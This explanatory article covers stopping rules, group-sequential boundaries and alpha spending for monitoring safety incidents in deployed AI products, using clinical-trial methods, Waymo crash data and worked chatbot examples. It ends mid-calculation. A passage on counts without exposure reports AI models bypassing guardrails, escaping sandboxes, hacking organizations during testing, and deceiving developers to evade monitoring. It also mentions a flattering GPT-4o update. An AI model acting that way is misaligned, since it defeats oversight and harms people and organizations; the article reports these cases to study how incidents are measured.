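# Stopping rules for monitoring safety incidents in deployed AI systems, and the ethics of stopping early

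## Why repeated checks need a stopping rule

A stopping rule is a plan, written before monitoring begins, that fixes when a team will examine its accumulating data and what result will make it stop. Clinical trials have used such rules for decades. Results in a trial arrive patient by patient, and the people in charge must keep deciding whether to continue the treatment. A company with an AI product on the market faces much the same decision. As it receives reports of harm to users, it must eventually choose whether to withdraw the product, return to an earlier version or carry on.

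An *incident* is an event involving the AI system that meets a written definition of harm or dangerous failure. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which the team counts incidents, measured in conversations for a chatbot or miles for a driverless car. The *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure. The team compares it with a *baseline rate* that it treats as acceptable for the purposes of the test. A *look* is a planned analysis of the data so far, which trial statisticians call an "interim analysis".

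### How repeated looks produce false alarms

Suppose a team checks its incident count every Monday and withdraws the product if the count is so high that chance alone would produce it only one week in twenty. This is a reasonable test for a single Monday. Over a year, however, the chance that an acceptable product passes every check is 0.95^52, or about 7%. The team therefore has about a 93% chance of withdrawing a product whose true incident rate stayed at the baseline.

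Testing the running total instead of each week's count reduces the problem but does not remove it. It helps because each total contains all the data in the one before it, so the two tend to agree. In *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe set out to measure the effect, including how likely a researcher is to get a "significant" result somewhere in the first 50 tests, and whether the effect becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests. Pocock published similar figures for cancer researchers in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978). The figures assume two equally good treatments, a normally distributed outcome, and a two-sided 5% test (one that raises the alarm if either treatment looks better), repeated at equal intervals on all the data so far.

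| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The error rate rises fastest over the first few looks. Five looks nearly triple it, while going from 50 looks to 100 adds only five percentage points. But it keeps rising, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain. A running total always fluctuates around its expected value, and a team that stops the first time it strays too far never collects the later data that might have brought it back.

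Armitage had worked on sequential methods since the 1950s. In *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, he recalls writing a report, now lost, on how researchers might have used them in trials that had already finished. His co-author Klim McPherson put the problem of repeated checks to doctors in a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1974. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* that he also urged researchers to write the number and timing of looks at the data into the trial's protocol beforehand.

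Clinical trials were slow to adopt stopping rules. Pocock described a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 investigators had analyzed results while the trial was still running, most often every four or six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. According to Gluud and Thorlund, adjusting for repeated checks became routine only after the software matured and US and European regulators endorsed planned interim analyses, in guidance that first appeared in 1998.

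### The cost of waiting for certainty

A team could avoid almost all false alarms by looking once, at the end, with a strict threshold. But according to Pocock, cancer researchers generally considered it unethical, and very inefficient, to wait for every patient's result before drawing any conclusion. The ethical concern, according to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a biostatistics course text, is that patients may be receiving a treatment that the researchers could already have known to be inferior. With an AI product, waiting harms everyone who has an incident after the data were good enough to justify a stop but before anybody looked at them.

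*Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Yao, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) defines a type I error as finding a safety problem where none exists, and a type II error as missing one that does. In its method for trials where every patient gets the same drug, researchers specify two event rates in advance, one acceptable and one unacceptable. The paper suggests 5% and 20% as possible limits on the chances of type I and type II errors, respectively.

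The same quantities apply to incident monitoring. The *false-alarm probability*, or alpha, is the chance of stopping at any look when the true rate equals the baseline. *Power* is the chance of stopping when the true rate is a stated amount above the baseline, so a power of 80% leaves a 20% chance of missing the problem. The *stopping boundary* is the count, or the value of a test statistic, that triggers a stop if the data reach it at a look. The false-alarm probability and power are calculated over the whole series of looks, so a team that uses a 5% test at each of ten looks has an overall false-alarm probability above 5%.

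PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, an online guide from the University of Sheffield, says that stopping a trial over a safety concern does not typically require a formal rule. Pocock, too, expected the final decision to be subjective, with statistical evidence as a primary factor. Relying on judgment seems right for an event that is alarming on its own, such as a death with an obvious cause. It works less well for a harm that occurs at a low rate even when the product is performing acceptably, because no single case can distinguish a good version from a bad one and the team must rely on the count. Yao and colleagues recommend setting criteria for serious adverse events at the outset, even in trials with no comparison group.

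### A worked example: 2 serious incidents per million conversations

Serious incidents are rare events spread over a very large number of opportunities, and the usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. It has a single parameter, the mean μ, which equals the incident rate multiplied by the exposure. The probability of seeing exactly *k* incidents is

P(*k*) = e^(−μ) · μ^*k* / *k*!

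The standard deviation is the square root of μ. A count with a mean of 4 therefore has a standard deviation of 2 and falls between 2 and 6 about 80% of the time. People easily misread small counts because the spread is large relative to the mean.

The Poisson model assumes that incidents occur independently and at a constant rate over the period. Real incidents can cluster. For example, a trick for getting round a chatbot's safeguards may spread on a forum and produce a dozen cases in an afternoon. Counts then vary more than the model predicts, and false alarms become more common than calculated.

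Suppose a chatbot's developer accepts a baseline of 2 serious incidents per million conversations and fears a rate of 4 per million. The team plans to check the total number of incidents twice, after 2 million and 4 million conversations, with a one-sided test because it cares only about too many incidents. It makes no allowance for checking twice. For each check, it picks a count that a chatbot at the baseline rate would reach about one time in twenty, which gives 8 for the first check and 13 for the second.

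| | After 2 million | After 4 million | At either look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents at the baseline rate | 4 | 8 | – |
| Expected incidents at the feared rate | 8 | 16 | – |
| Unadjusted threshold | 8 | 13 | – |
| Chance of reaching it at the baseline rate | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| Chance of reaching it at the feared rate | 55% | 81% | 83% |

The plan has a 9.0% chance of a false alarm, well above the chance for either look alone. The team cannot hit 5% exactly because incidents come in whole numbers. Raising the later threshold from 13 to 14 lowers the chance of reaching it from 6.4% to 3.4%. The power is 83%, so the plan would miss a chatbot with twice the accepted incident rate about one time in six.

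The early look adds very little to that power, since a single look at 4 million conversations would already give 81%. But if the chatbot really is running at the feared rate, the early look gives the team a 55% chance of finding out 2 million conversations sooner. Those 2 million conversations would bring 8 serious incidents on average, 4 more than the developer had accepted. Stricter thresholds would bring the 9.0% back down but would also reduce power.

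### How a product on sale differs from a trial

Statisticians developed these methods for trials, and a deployed AI product differs from a trial in several ways that affect the calculations or the ethics.

Most large trials have a control group of patients who receive another treatment or a placebo over the same period. A product that everyone gets at once has no such group, so the team must find its baseline elsewhere.

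Exposure also grows much faster in a deployed AI system than in a clinical trial. The median cancer trial in Pocock's survey enrolled 33 patients a year and would have needed more than four years to reach its target. A chatbot with a million conversations a day reaches the second look of the worked example on its fourth day. The team can have an answer within the week, but harm accumulates just as fast while people deliberate.

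A drug normally keeps the same formula from the first patient to the last, whereas developers update AI systems while people are using them. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026) highlights this as a difficulty for regulators. Even when the model stays fixed, a hospital's patients, equipment and clinical practice change around it, as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

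Trial participants have agreed to take part and signed a form that explains the risks, and Yao and colleagues note that they may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. A chatbot's users have not enrolled in an experiment, and an incident may hurt somebody who has never used the product.

An AI developer often counts its own product's safety incidents, and it loses revenue if the count leads to a stop. Drug companies also have a stake in their trials, but many large trials have an independent data monitoring committee that reviews the interim results.

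### How rare formal plans are

In medical AI, outsiders can count published surveillance plans because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary document for devices that it allows onto the market. Dolin and colleagues cite a review finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a post-deployment surveillance plan. The reviewers read the documents for 692 devices and found a prospective study for post-market surveillance in 62. A manufacturer may monitor its device without mentioning this in the summary, so the figure could understate actual monitoring.

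The monitoring that does take place is often "manual, sporadic, and reactive", according to Dolin and colleagues, and patients may already have come to significant harm by the time clinicians notice a decline. In their position paper, they argue for tests with explicit error rates. They cover predictive systems, such as diagnostic tools and risk scores, and deliberately leave out large language models, so the 9% figure cannot be applied to chatbots.

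*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. It could link 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to a registered trial, and only 3 to a trial that evaluated outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The paper notes that missing publications do not prove missing oversight, since manufacturers also have to report to the FDA. But those reports are a weak substitute, because *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the agency's adverse-event database was missing substantial data and that much of the remaining information was inaccurate or vague. Plans for updating a device are somewhat more common than the 9% for surveillance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*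 found that 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 reported one.

Hospitals, which mostly use these tools rather than sell them, report much higher figures. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of adopting hospitals evaluated and monitored their models after implementation. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* gives 79% for hospitals using predictive AI in the same year. Both figures count monitoring of any sort. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026) describes a practical surveillance plan as one that specifies what the team monitors, how often, in which patients, and what happens when a signal passes a threshold set in advance. A hospital could report that it monitors its models without having decided any of this.

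## What counts as an incident, and compared with what

The worked example took three numbers as given: how many serious incidents occurred, how many conversations the chatbot had, and the rate of 2 per million that its developer accepts. Each depends on choices people make before any statistical analysis. Changing any of these choices can push a count over a stopping boundary even when the product stays the same.

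### Deciding what to count

Public definitions disagree about whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on news reports, accepts "near harm" events as well as alleged harms. The EU's AI Act requires actual harm for a "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 covers a much narrower set of events at the largest developers, mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophes. But it also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk, even when nobody is hurt.

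These laws define what a company must report so narrowly that a stopping rule using their definitions would often have almost nothing to count. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are more common, so a rule that counts them can reach a decision sooner. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries collect them systematically and that AI has no widely used equivalent. But near misses indicate the amount of harm only while the ratio between the two stays steady. A new filter that blocks dangerous replies at the last moment, for example, could raise the number of near misses while making users safer.

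A team can also keep separate counts for different levels of severity. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, and 0.67 causing any injury. The broader class has about sixty times as many events, so a team can detect a change in it much sooner. An even broader class would include many trivial events, because in 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

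The result can depend on which class of incident is counted. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. For crashes involving any property damage or injury, three of six comparisons showed a statistically significant reduction.

The number of incidents also depends on how repeated harms are counted. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that these represented 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries that described whole groups of users or chatbots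 accounted for nearly all of the increase in estimated harms.

A team faces a similar choice when a dozen cases all come from one trick for getting round the safeguards. Counting them as one incident suits the Poisson model but leaves out eleven of the people affected. The team could count cases with the same cause once for the test and still record the number of people harmed.

Incident counts leave out harms that nobody thought to define, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

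### Human reviewers and automated classifiers

Somebody or something has to apply the definition to each case. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 collisions involving self-driving vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes for 80 collisions, maybe for 79 and no for 577.

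Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that the study compared with human crashes, 39 were "maybe" cases. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate with these cases included, and would have been about 88% below without them. Teoh and colleagues chose the figure less favorable to Waymo, but they say that reading every account will become unsustainable as the number of vehicles grows.

A chatbot with a million conversations a day is far beyond that point, so developers use automated classifiers. Suppose the developer in the worked example has a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. About 2 in a million conversations involve a serious incident, so for every million, the classifier flags at most those 2 and about 1,000 harmless ones.

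If the true incident rate doubles, the expected number of flags rises from about 1,002 to about 1,004. The number of false flags has a standard deviation of about 32, so nobody would notice the increase. But if users take up a new subject that raises the classifier's false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, the team sees 100 extra flags. A stopping boundary based on raw flags would therefore respond mainly to changes in the classifier's errors and hardly at all to changes in the true incident rate.

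Collecting more data is a poor way to compensate for false positives. Monitoring based on raw flags would need about 1.5 billion conversations to match the 81% power that accurately counted incidents give at 4 million, and the false-positive rate would have to stay constant throughout.

The flags therefore need review. At five minutes each, 1,000 flags a day take about 83 hours of work. The reviewers must also be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm one harmless flag in 500, they add 2 false incidents per million conversations, enough to make a chatbot at the baseline rate appear to have reached the feared rate of 4. A second review of the confirmed cases would catch most of these mistakes with little extra work, because there are only about 4 confirmed cases per million conversations.

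Using another AI model for the review introduces different errors. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a large language model to classify crashes from the operators' written accounts. In 26 crashes, the separately recorded point of contact indicated that the self-driving vehicle had hit the other party. The model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes this to the operators' wording, which influenced the model even though it was instructed to use the geometry of the contact. A model that reviews a chatbot's transcripts might be similarly influenced by the chatbot's own account of what it did.

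Classifiers also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer can allow for misses if their rate is steady. For example, if a classifier finds half of all incidents, the developer can expect it to find 1 per million at the baseline rate and set the boundary accordingly. But if an upgrade lets it find all of them, the count doubles even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The baseline and the new data therefore need to use the same definition, classifier and review process.

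### Counts without exposure

In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails or escaping from sandboxes (sealed-off test environments). According to Axios's sources, the incidents came from both internal testing and the real world, and included both failed and successful attempts. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

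Nobody can turn that total into an incident rate, because it covers two companies and many kinds of event, and some of the tests were deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, but the testers had chosen tasks that were impossible to complete any other way. Mills adds that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage produces a large count. If they doubled their testing, the total could go up even if every model had improved. The reports may still reveal serious failures, each of which deserves investigation.

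A smaller count from Anthropic does have a denominator. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the company found three such incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, or about 21 per million. This rate cannot be compared with a baseline of 2 per million conversations, because a run of a cybersecurity test is very different from a customer's conversation.

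US companies must report their driverless cars' crashes but not the miles the cars drive, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. So Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Jang included every operator by comparing the mix of crash types instead, but this cannot show whether the cars crash more or less often than people do.

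Even with good exposure data, the units have to match. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. A company that compared its own crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make its fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is. A chatbot's incidents might be counted per conversation or per message. If a new version keeps people talking for twice as long, incidents per conversation could rise while incidents per message stay flat. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, which is a useful test for choosing a unit.

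### When the total matters more than the rate

Mengesha and colleagues classify harms by whether exposure and harm per use rise or fall between two periods. A harm is "escalating" if both rise, and "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per use falls. They studied chatbot conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and classified the harm as mitigating.

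| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% |

Harm per use fell to about 55% of its earlier level, but the total rose by two thirds because exposure tripled.

These figures are rough. OpenAI stated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied that rate to every chatbot. They took the share of harmful responses from OpenAI's results on especially challenging conversations, which may make ordinary use look worse than it was. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a 58.6% chance that the case is "mitigating" and a 9.8% chance that it is "escalating", with the rest unclassifiable.

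If the estimates are about right, a stopping rule based on the rate would have shown steady improvement during a year in which 1.6 million more conversations went badly. Whether the rate is the right measure depends on the decision. It is right when a developer is choosing between a new version and the old one, because people will have much the same conversations either way, so the version with the lower rate does less harm.

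The total matters more when the developer is deciding whether to expand, admit a new group of users, or keep the product on the market. The alternative in these cases is that some conversations never happen, so the comparison depends on what would have replaced them. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract any harm that the AI system prevents by displacing other causes. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning might otherwise have called a crisis line or contacted no one.

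A developer could handle this with a second boundary on the number of incidents per week, regardless of exposure. At 2 incidents per million and a million conversations a day, the chatbot in the worked example has 14 serious incidents a week. If use triples while the rate falls to 1.1 per million, the weekly count rises to 23. That would be an improvement under the first boundary, but the developer might have to halt growth because the count had crossed the second.

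### Choosing a baseline

The most convenient baseline is the previous version of the same product. The developer already has its data, often from the same classifier and reviewers, and can use the comparison to judge whether an update made things worse. However, the old rate is an estimate, and users may have changed since the developer measured it. The standard can also slip over successive updates. If each update raises the incident rate by 10%, the team may not detect any single increase, yet after eight updates the rate will have more than doubled.

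A concurrent control group removes the differences in timing. The developer randomly assigns some users to the old version and some to the new one over the same weeks, so a news story or a change to the classifier affects both groups. This design needs a much larger sample because the team has to estimate two small rates instead of one. Detecting a doubling from 2 to 4 per million with roughly 80% power would take about 9 million conversations on each version, whereas 4 million on the new version were enough with a known baseline.

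An absolute ceiling, like the 2 per million in the worked example, needs no comparison group and stays the same from one version to the next. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) consider a rule of this kind for medical software, which requires average accuracy to stay above a threshold fixed in advance, and a stricter rule with a separate threshold for each group of patients.

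The stricter rule can detect a rise in one group's incident rate that barely changes the overall rate. If teenagers account for 5% of a chatbot's conversations and only their incident rate rises, from 2 to 10 per million, the overall rate rises from 2 to just 2.4. But separate thresholds require more tests, so false alarms accumulate again, and Feng and colleagues question how much power such a procedure would have.

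The harder problem with a ceiling is justifying the number. One way is to base it on human performance where people already do the same job. Driving is the best-documented case.

### Waymo against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator. The human figures come from police records.

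Waymo adjusts the human rate in two ways. US government researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the rate to include them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary widely within a city.

| Analysis | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
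|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 7.1 million miles | Any injury | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |

The human injury rate in the IIHS study is less than half the human rate Waymo uses, yet the two reductions are almost identical. Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported human crashes, but they also left out Waymo's minor ones. Each analysis therefore counts crashes consistently for Waymo and human drivers. It would be a mistake to compare Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the IIHS baseline of 1.49, which would mix the two methods and give a reduction of only 55%.

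An independent study agrees with Waymo's own, so it is hard to dismiss the result as an artifact of Waymo's method, though both rely on Waymo's mileage. What people infer from the result is more open to objection. Human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating the average is easier than matching a sober and attentive driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has local figures for how far sober people drive.

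Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo vehicles in their sample. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between self-driving and human drivers in the share of crashes that cause injury. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, as the IIHS study acknowledges, but extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse it. The results also apply only to the places studied, and Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concern that the cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads.

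The comparison with human drivers has another weakness as a basis for stopping. The human injury-crash rate is 5.6 times Waymo's, so a faulty software update could double Waymo's rate and still leave it 64% below the human rate, too low to trigger an alarm set at that level. The previous software version is a far more sensitive baseline for catching a bad update, while the human comparison is better suited to deciding whether driverless cars should be on those streets at all. Waymo itself uses a process separate from its crash statistics to decide whether a release is safe enough.

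Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported for Fortune in November that California had declared the cars an "imminent hazard" and removed them from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. The 82% figure has no direct bearing on that decision. A count of injury crashes also leaves out any incident in which a car drives into a construction zone without hurting anyone.

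Waymo has revised its measurements. In October 2024 it began identifying injuries by reading case materials instead of relying on a coded field, and it adjusted the human benchmark to account for location (Waymo, 2025). According to later release notes, it also stopped displaying police-reported crashes on its website because California's records miss many minor ones, but it still offered the data for download (Waymo, 2025). These are defensible improvements to a public scorecard, but in a stopping rule, changes like these would need to be settled before anyone saw the results. Otherwise, the team could pick the version that kept the product running.

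### When the system changes the outcomes

Some AI systems have much more influence over the outcomes people use to judge them than Waymo's cars have over human drivers' crashes on other streets. Feng and colleagues examine an algorithm that predicts which hospital patients will have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. Clinicians see the prediction and decide whether to schedule a follow-up appointment within five days.

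Suppose the algorithm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would be readmitted without intervention. The clinicians arrange appointments for all 100 and prevent 20 of those readmissions, so the share of warnings that look correct drops from 40% to 20%. A monitor that raises an alarm when this share falls below 30% would do so here because the clinicians acted on the warnings and prevented readmissions.

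Looking only at patients who had no appointment does not solve the problem. If clinicians trust the algorithm, they give appointments to the patients most at risk, leaving a healthier group without them. That group's low readmission rate makes the algorithm's warnings look less accurate than they are and its reassurances more accurate. Feng and colleagues show that such biases can produce extra false alarms, reduce the power to detect a real decline, or both.

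They list other ways the data can mislead. Patients may leave a hospital system because of how the algorithm has performed. Emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient the algorithm had labeled high-risk. Chatbots could plausibly have similar effects. If people who have a bad experience with one stop using it, the incident rate may fall because the most vulnerable users have left.

One remedy is to assign follow-up appointments at random, which breaks the link between the prediction and the treatment but withholds an appointment from some patients with a high predicted risk of returning. The alternative is to let clinicians decide, then correct for their choices statistically by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their level of risk. That works only if patients at every level of risk have some chance of going without an appointment. If clinicians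 follow up every high-risk patient, the hospital has no data on how such patients fare without an appointment.

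## How boundaries are set for a planned series of checks

The chatbot team in the worked example chose thresholds of 8 and 13 incidents by treating each look as if it were the only one, which gave a 9.0% chance of a false alarm. A *group-sequential test* instead sets the thresholds for a limited number of looks together, so that the false-alarm probability over the whole series stays at a level the team chose in advance.

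In *Group sequential methods in the design and analysis of clinical trials* (1977), Pocock proposed dividing the patients in a trial into equal groups and testing all the data collected so far after each group. He did so because the sequential designs of the time were often impractical.

### Choosing the looks and the false-alarm probability

The team first decides how many checks to make and when. It should schedule them by the amount of data collected, which may grow faster or slower than planned. In *Interim Analysis*, DeMets and Lan (1994) measure the progress of a survival trial by its *information fraction*, the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. For a chatbot, the team can divide the number of conversations so far by the planned total, so a check after 2 million of 4 million conversations has an information fraction of 0.5.

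Next, the team chooses the total false-alarm probability. The usual 5% applies to one series of looks, but monitoring a product on sale, unlike a clinical trial, has no planned end. At a million conversations a day, the chatbot team would complete its plan in four days. If it kept repeating the plan, with a 4.5% chance of a false alarm each time, an acceptable chatbot would set off a false alarm about once every three months. A team that wants fewer false alarms needs a longer plan or a smaller false-alarm probability for each plan.

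A team that monitors several kinds of harm has to divide the total false-alarm probability among them. *Novel Use of Hydroxyurea in an African Region With Malaria*, the protocol for a drug trial in children, has separate stopping rules for severe malaria and for death, each with a false-alarm probability of 2.5%, which keeps the total at 5%.

The team then divides the total among the looks, calculates boundaries that use no more than each look's share, and works out the power. If the power is too low, it plans for more exposure and repeats these steps. How the team divides the total determines how bad the early results must be before it stops.

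### The standard shapes

Trial statisticians usually state a boundary as a z value, the difference between the observed and expected results in standard deviations. For a single two-sided 5% test, the boundary is 1.96. *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) gives the boundaries for five equally spaced checks under Pocock's method and O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 method. The table also includes boundaries for the Haybittle–Peto rule, converted from the significance levels in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

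| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.29 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.29 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. To stop the trial, a result must be significant at about the 1.6% level (z = 2.41). A trial that reaches its last look with z = 2.2 therefore falls short, even though that result would have been significant without the earlier looks. Many clinicians find this hard to accept, according to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

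O'Brien and Fleming's boundary starts very high and falls at each later look. At look *k* of five, it equals 2.04 × √(5/*k*). An acceptable treatment has about a 5-in-a-million chance of crossing it at the first look, and the boundary at the last look is close to that of an ordinary test. For incident counts, the formula requires roughly the same excess over the expected number at every look, whereas Pocock's requires a smaller excess at the early looks, when few incidents are expected.

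The Haybittle–Peto rule uses one very strict threshold, 3.29 (the 0.1% level), for all the early checks and the ordinary threshold for the last. DeMets and Lan describe a version that uses 3.5 instead. The rule controls the false-alarm probability only approximately, but the error is small, since four early checks at the 0.1% level can add at most 0.4 percentage points to the 5% from the final check.

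Wang and Tsiatis put the first two shapes into a single family in 1987. With *K* looks, the boundary at look *k* is

z(*k*) = C × (*K*/*k*)^(½ − Δ)

where the team chooses Δ and then finds the constant C that gives the desired false-alarm probability. Setting Δ to 0 gives O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, and 0.5 gives Pocock's. With five looks and Δ = 0.25, the boundary falls from about 3.2 to about 2.1. Martens and Lian, in *Create and Evaluate Stopping Rules for Safety Monitoring*, provide free software that calculates all three for adverse events. It also reports the number of events to expect under each rule, which is particularly useful when the events are injuries.

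O'Brien and Fleming's shape has become popular in trials partly because its last boundary is so close to 1.96 that a trial needs few extra patients to keep its power. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* tried it on the randomized comparisons that software companies run between versions of a product. With one early look, the maximum sample rose from 500 to between 502 and 519, depending on which results allowed an early stop.

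A Pocock-type design requires more patients and events than an O'Brien–Fleming-type design. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, a reanalysis of a multiple myeloma trial, found that the Pocock-type design needed 838 patients and 503 events, while the O'Brien–Fleming-type design needed 702 patients and 393 events.

### Alpha spending

The original methods required a team to fix the number of looks at the data in advance and space them equally. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, showed how hard this was in practice. Its monitoring board planned seven looks with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. At the sixth, the test statistic was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and after long discussion the trial stopped almost a year early.

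DeMets and Lan recount that critics then questioned the procedure. The board had met according to the calendar, so the number of deaths between meetings varied. The board might also have wanted an extra meeting between the fifth and sixth looks, or a month after the sixth, and the method did not allow for one.

Lan and DeMets solved the problem by fixing the rate at which a trial uses up its false-alarm probability instead of fixing the looks. An *alpha-spending* function, α(*t*), gives the amount that the team may have used by information fraction *t*. It starts at zero and reaches the chosen total, α, when *t* = 1. The two usual functions produce boundaries close to the older ones:

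Pocock type: α(*t*) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)*t*)

O'Brien–Fleming type: α(*t*) = 2 − 2Φ(*z*/√*t*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and *z* is 1.96 when α is 5%. Lan and DeMets also considered spending at a constant rate. With a one-sided total of 5%, the three functions allow the following amounts.

| Share of planned data collected | Pocock type | Constant rate | O'Brien–Fleming type |
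|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

At the first look, the team sets the boundary so that an acceptable product has a probability α(*t*₁) of crossing it. At the second, it sets the boundary so that such a product has a probability α(*t*₂) − α(*t*₁) of staying below the first boundary and then crossing the second, and it continues in the same way at each later look. The calculation uses only the past and present looks, so the team does not need to know when the next one will be or how many will follow. It does need to know the planned total amount of information to calculate the information fraction.

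Lan and DeMets found that the O'Brien–Fleming type of boundary could be very conservative at the start, and they suggested capping it at 3.5. In their example with five looks and a one-sided significance level of 5%, the cap lowers the first boundary from 4.23 to 3.50. The second rises from 2.89 to 2.91, and the other three stay the same. A team can therefore lower an extreme early boundary with almost no change to the later ones.

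### The chatbot calculation

The chatbot team still plans two looks, but now wants the overall probability of a false alarm to be at most 5%. At the baseline rate, it expects a total of 4 incidents by the first look and 8 by the second.

Pocock-type spending allows a 3.1% chance of a false alarm by the halfway point. By the Poisson formula, an acceptable chatbot has a 5.1% chance of 8 or more incidents by then and a 2.1% chance of 9 or more. The first boundary is therefore 9 incidents, and the unused 1.0% carries over to the second look.

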